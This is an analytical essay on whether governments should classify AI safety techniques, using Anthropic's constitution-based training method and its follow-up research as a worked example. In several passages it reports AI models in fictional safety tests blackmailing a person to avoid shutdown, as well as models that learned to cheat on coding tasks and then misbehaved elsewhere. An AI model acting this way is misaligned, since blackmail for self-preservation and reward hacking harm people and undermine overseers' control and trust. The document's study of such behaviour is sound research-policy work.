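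Whether a pause would produce such a delay depends on how far behind the rivals are. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates are for AI models in general, and the gap in code-breaking could be larger or smaller. If that gap is also about 90 days, a pause of several months could mean that American defenders learn of a weakness after a foreign government does.

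The case for secrecy is stronger here than it was in 1978. Davida's and Nicolai's devices would have protected their users, while publishing an attack on a widely used cipher could expose millions of people who have not yet replaced it. That danger shrinks as people switch to new encryption, so the secrecy need not be permanent. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, though many other organisations will probably take longer. The companies have not said whether or when they will publish the methods.

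## What does the evidence suggest about classifying AI safety techniques?

Nobody has measured how classifying an AI safety technique (a method for training, testing, understanding or monitoring AI systems to prevent harm) affects later research. The evidence on inventions suggests that classification could hold back that research substantially. Peacetime secrecy orders seem to have reduced later work around a hidden invention by about a third, and safety techniques, like ciphers, also need outsiders to find the flaws that their developers missed. The benefit of secrecy is less clear than it is for a weapon, because a rival that steals a safety technique may end up with safer AI.

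### How a technique could become secret

A secrecy order would apply only if someone applied for a patent. Safety researchers mostly publish papers and code instead, and a developer worried about an order could avoid one by not filing.

Ordinary classification does not require a patent application, but it applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. The government therefore normally could not classify a method that a company developed with its own money, though it might be able to classify joint work. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to set up a classified process for assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets officials share the results with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Three days later, a presidential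 memorandum told defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry on securing advanced AI. This could include joint testing and research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government would have a much stronger claim to classify a safety technique that came out of such a project.

There is no public sign that the government has classified an AI safety technique. The closest case may be the work described in an August article by Tucker (2026), *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures*.

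A contract can keep a technique secret no matter who owns it. Under the June order, developers can choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other outside partners get them, on terms that include nondisclosure. Those terms seem meant mainly to stop officials from leaking the companies' secrets, but a contract could also stop a company from publishing what the government's tests revealed about its safeguards. Outsiders can't check whether any contract does this, because the framework is not public. Officials reportedly finalised it in early August (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

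Export controls can apply directly to a company's private work. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign person could receive its Mythos and Fable models. This included foreigners who worked for Anthropic, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic responded by removing access for everyone, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. The letter stayed secret until Bloomberg published it four days later. The department has since authorised release to specific partners.

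According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, a letter of this kind takes effect immediately, without the usual public comment period. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

The June letter covered models, but a similar letter could cover an unpublished training method. The export rules generally exclude public information. Such a letter would not hide the method from Americans, but it could split a research team that has foreign members.

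The government can also make a request instead of issuing an order. In 2026, it reportedly asked AI companies to pause cryptography research. Outsiders may never hear of such requests.

### How safety research differs from patented inventions

The secrecy-order studies counted patents, but safety researchers share their work through papers, code and trained models, so secrecy should do more harm to later research. Patents took so long to appear that a short secrecy order hid little. Researchers can put a safety paper online as soon as they finish it, so classification would start to hold back later work almost immediately. Researchers also tend to learn more from papers than from patents, because people who write papers want others to use and cite their work. For example, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) released all the code, data and models for *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*,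 including versions saved partway through training.

The owner of a classified AI safety technique would probably lose less than a patent applicant under a secrecy order. The order postpones the patent and can keep the product off the market. A developer could probably keep selling a model trained with a classified technique, since customers can use the model without learning how the developer trained it.

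A few large developers and many small outside groups do AI safety research. The large developers resemble the wartime research contractors. Secrecy caused no detectable loss of later work on the contractors' inventions, perhaps because contractors could sometimes share them. The outside groups look more like the other wartime owners, who had no such access. If officials cleared only the large developers, secrecy might hinder research much more at the outside groups than at those companies, where the effect might be small.

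The response to one recent method gives an idea of who these outsiders are. In May 2026 Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, described how Anthropic teaches its Claude models to behave ethically. At least four papers had drawn on or cited this work by the end of November:

- Minder and colleagues did much of their work at EPFL in Switzerland, with co-authors at several other universities.
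- *Constitutional adapters* (2026) adapts Anthropic's recipe for producing training examples.
- Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, came from ETH Zurich, two American universities and two fellowship programmes.
- Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, came from Anthropic and MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers.

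Fellows and researchers at foreign universities would have particular trouble getting American security clearances, which normally go only to citizens. This makes classification more harmful, though these outsiders may matter less than public papers suggest, because a developer's own follow-up work may appear only in its next model.

Companies already keep much of their safety work private, so classification would do less additional harm, since it can remove only what they would otherwise have published. A team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran into this secrecy when following up on an Anthropic study, which had found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the team explains that it lacked the details of Anthropic's training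 and access to Claude's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It called this "a blocker" for follow-up work and set out to reproduce the finding. It could try only because Anthropic had published the finding and outlined the experiment, and classification would have hidden both.

The faster pace of AI research has mixed effects. The earliest of the four papers above appeared about three months after Anthropic's post, and AI systems may shorten such gaps further. *Automated alignment researchers* (2026), an Anthropic paper, describes AI agents that search the literature, propose a safety method and test it by training a model for about 30 minutes. Their best methods significantly reduced the targeted problem across ten kinds of failure. A year of secrecy would therefore hold back many more rounds of research than in chemistry or radar. It would also keep the classified technique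 out of the literature that such agents search.

However, fast research also makes it more likely that someone else will discover the same technique within months, after which secrecy does little good or harm. A fast pace therefore probably makes the first year of secrecy more harmful and later years less so.

Secrecy is clearly more harmful when an invention needs outside tests, as AI safety techniques do. Customers soon notice if a synthetic resin is no good, but a safety technique can seem to work in the developer's own tests and then fail in a situation nobody there thought of. The developer also has a commercial interest in believing it works.

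At least one government already wants to restrict outside testing. Stan reported in September that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK AI Security Institute tested them (*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026).

### A worked example: Anthropic's method

Anthropic developed the method after its Claude 4 models behaved badly in tests with fictional scenarios. In one test, a model reads emails showing that the person about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can use this to blackmail him.

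Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations very similar to the tests. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell surprisingly little, from 22 percent to 15 percent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1 percent.

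The researchers then tried examples that looked much less like the tests, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. They produced these roughly as follows:

1. They divided Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants the model to have, into sections.
2. Claude wrote and revised a user's request for help with a difficult problem related to a section.
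3. Claude drafted an answer.
4. Claude reread the conversation alongside that section and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

This matched the best earlier result with 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) instead of about 85 million. The last step mattered most, because without it the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent.

The method also includes an earlier stage of training on invented documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. In one experiment, this training cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. In another, the benefit of such documents lasted through a later stage of training that rewards good responses.

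If the government had classified all this in May 2026 for three years, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) would still have been public, because it came out in January. Secrecy would have hidden how Anthropic teaches the constitution and how well the teaching works.

Anthropic would probably have lost the least. It had applied these techniques to every Claude model since Opus 4.5 and could have kept using them, although its staff might have needed clearances. It would mainly have lost outside criticism of its work.

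A study by Khursheed and colleagues is an example of what it would have missed. They trained an open model on three versions of the same five rules. The first gave no reasons, the second included an instruction to follow the rules because the model's constitution assigned them, and the third justified the rules by a broader value. They then trained the models further, rewarding them for breaking some of the rules. All three models learned to break them, and the reasons made little difference.

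This result does not refute Anthropic's finding that reasons matter. The model was small, the broader value was unusual (supporting America), and Anthropic never claimed its method would withstand training that rewards bad behaviour. But a developer would want to know about the result before relying on the method. One of the three researchers works at Anthropic, so the company might have run a similar test in secret, though probably with fewer people involved.

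Other developers would have had to work out the method for themselves, but they could have built on earlier work. Anthropic had described an earlier form of training with a constitution in 2022, and in *Thomson* (2026) another model developer describes using a constitution to reward good answers on contested political issues. Khursheed and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Li and colleagues, which found that explaining the values behind a model's rules made the model less likely to misuse them. A capable rival could probably have found something similar to Anthropic's method within a year or two.

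A rival would have been less likely to discover what does not work. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on situations very similar to the tests improved its test scores but not its behaviour in separate, broader audits. A developer that didn't know this could train its model on such situations, get excellent test scores, and release a model that was much less safe than it seemed. Keeping this finding secret might therefore do more harm than keeping the method secret.

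Secrecy would have affected the four papers by outside researchers very differently. *Constitutional adapters* follows Anthropic's instructions for producing advice examples, including the wording of one prompt, so it could not have existed in the same form. Khursheed and colleagues set out partly to test a claim from Anthropic's post, so their study would at least have looked different.

The other two depended on it less. Nutter and colleagues wanted to study models trained on invented documents with less retraining. Developers would ideally add such documents early in training, but then they have to repeat all the later stages to see the effect. The researchers instead trained an early version of a model on the documents, recorded how its weights changed, and added the same changes to the finished model. This did less damage than the usual shortcut of training the finished model directly,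 which made models more likely to treat invented companies and fictional characters as real. Teaching a constitution is only one use for this technique, so the researchers would probably have developed it anyway.

Minder and colleagues had a broader aim too. They inserted short comments, written from the point of view of an AI with good values, into about 10 percent of the documents a model learns from at the start of training. They cite Anthropic's work as one of several earlier attempts to shape a model's values before the final stages of training.

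So perhaps two of the four papers depended heavily on Anthropic's method. That is far too small a sample to estimate a rate, but it shows that counting the papers that cite a technique can overstate what secrecy would remove. The count can also understate the loss, because secrecy would remove any later work those papers would have inspired, and we can infer little from four papers in half a year about how many would have followed in three years.

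The effect on adoption is the hardest to judge, because there is no public evidence that another large developer has adopted the full method. Kutasov and colleagues hope others will. If officials had let Anthropic share it with cleared competitors, as the wartime rubber companies shared their technology, secrecy might hardly have reduced adoption by large American developers. Small and foreign developers would have had to wait until May 2029. By then the method might have been obsolete, because Anthropic does not know whether it will keep working as models become more capable.

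### How many later works might be lost?

The peacetime estimates give a rough idea of scale. Suppose that researchers would have produced 30 works in the surrounding line of research over the three years if the method had been public. Reductions of 29 to 41 percent would then remove about 9 to 12 of them:

30 × 0.29 = 8.7

30 × 0.41 = 12.3

This calculation relies on several assumptions:

- **There would have been 30 works.** This number is invented. It covers research on teaching values to AI models in general, including work that never uses Anthropic's method, because the peacetime study counted citations to the older patents behind a secret invention.
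- **Papers respond to secrecy as patents did.** The loss could be larger, since researchers can usually build on a paper sooner than on a patent.
- **Three years of secrecy has the same effect as the orders behind the estimates.** The secrecy orders in the study most often lasted one year, but these estimates use only the ones that lasted more than three. The loss from exactly three years could therefore be smaller.
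- **Other researchers rediscover hidden ideas as often as inventors did in the 1980s and 1990s.** If AI makes rediscovery faster, the loss would be smaller.
- **Access is as limited as it was under those orders.** The loss would be smaller if more researchers had clearances and permission to share.
- **Work that moves to another subject counts as lost.** If it is just as useful there, the real loss would be smaller.

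The contractor result suggests a smaller loss if cleared researchers can share. If 10 of the 30 works would have come from cleared researchers who lose nothing, and the same percentages apply to the other 20, the loss would be 6 to 8 works.

Taken literally, the contractor result implies an even smaller number, since Anthropic is more like a wartime contractor than a lone inventor. But sharing is only one possible explanation for that result.

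The loss could also be larger. In one peacetime estimate, citations from owners outside defence contracting fell by 72 percent, which would remove about 14 of the 20 works by uncleared researchers. The 41 percent figure also has a wide margin of error, from about 26 to 56 percent, or a loss of 8 to 17 of the 30 works.

The range of 9 to 12 is therefore an illustration, not a forecast. It comes from treating a hypothetical number of papers as if they were patents from decades ago, and nobody knows how far the differences between papers and patents would cancel out. It also gives every work equal weight, although one that exposed a dangerous flaw could be worth more than all the others.

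### The case for secrecy

Some safety research reveals how safeguards fail. Developers need this information to repair the safeguards, but attackers could use it first. This is a good reason to withhold the details of a specific weakness until developers have fixed it, as security researchers do with software, but a weaker reason to classify a general method for training models to behave well.

Another worry is theft. The June executive order made it policy to protect American ingenuity and intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", and intelligence officials had similar fears about the companies' cryptography research. VandeHei compares the National Security Agency's hidden role in testing AI models to a secret regulatory regime, but he calls the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking". He argues that the NSA is the only federal agency with the expertise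 and staff to test the best models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis.

These arguments mostly concern what AI models can do, and apply less easily to methods for making them safe. The value of keeping a secret depends on the harm an adversary could do with it. If a Chinese developer stole Anthropic's method and used it to make its own models less likely to deceive people or resist being shut down, Americans would probably be better off too. In that case, secrecy would do harm even apart from the lost research.

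The best reply is that safety methods can also make AI more powerful. An army has little use for a model that ignores instructions, so a method that makes models more dependable could give a rival a military advantage. The American government values dependability for the same reason. According to the Congressional Research Service, the June memorandum requires AI systems for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

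The same methods can also teach values that their inventors would dislike. Khursheed and colleagues used a version of Anthropic's approach to make a model prefer American companies and six cheeses that are more common in America. An authoritarian government could presumably use it to make a model loyal to the ruling party. This is a drawback of openness, though such governments already have other ways to control what their models say.

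Secrecy may not prevent theft. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about AI models could attract attackers. When a company shares a technique with several agencies, it also increases the number of places the technique could be stolen from.

### The case for openness

Kutasov and colleagues say that testing by other developers is among the things "essential" for justified confidence in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. They warn that their results may depend on details of Anthropic's training that they did not document, and that other companies' models may respond differently. Anthropic gains a reputation for safety by publishing such work, so it has an interest in supporting openness. But the warning is more credible because it does little to make Anthropic's own results look good.

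Outside researchers have already shown that such tests can be useful. Without them, a developer might expect training on invented documents to solve more problems than it does. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that this training did not protect models from the wider misbehaviour that can follow when they learn to cheat on tasks. This result supports the caution of Kutasov and colleagues, who had said they did not expect their methods to stop models from learning to cheat.

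Critics of the government's framework for advanced models want more openness about its rules. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Conner asks whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments, which would limit who can test them. The Tech Policy Press opinion piece *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes a time limit on government reviews of new models, with release by default when it expires.

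An automatic end date would also suit classified AI safety techniques, because officials would have to justify each extension. Under both secrecy-order systems, officials tended to leave orders in place, and later research did not catch up after the orders ended. Because AI research moves quickly, the end date could be only a few months away.

On balance, openness seems better justified for methods that make models behave better, and secrecy for specific weaknesses that developers have not yet fixed. Researchers could probably publish most safety work that contains sensitive material if they removed or restricted that material. One group does something similar with a dataset that it does not want future AI models to learn from. According to *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), which uses the dataset, the group releases it only in encrypted form to keep it out of text collected from the web. Other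 researchers can still use a script to rebuild the training files and repeat the experiments.
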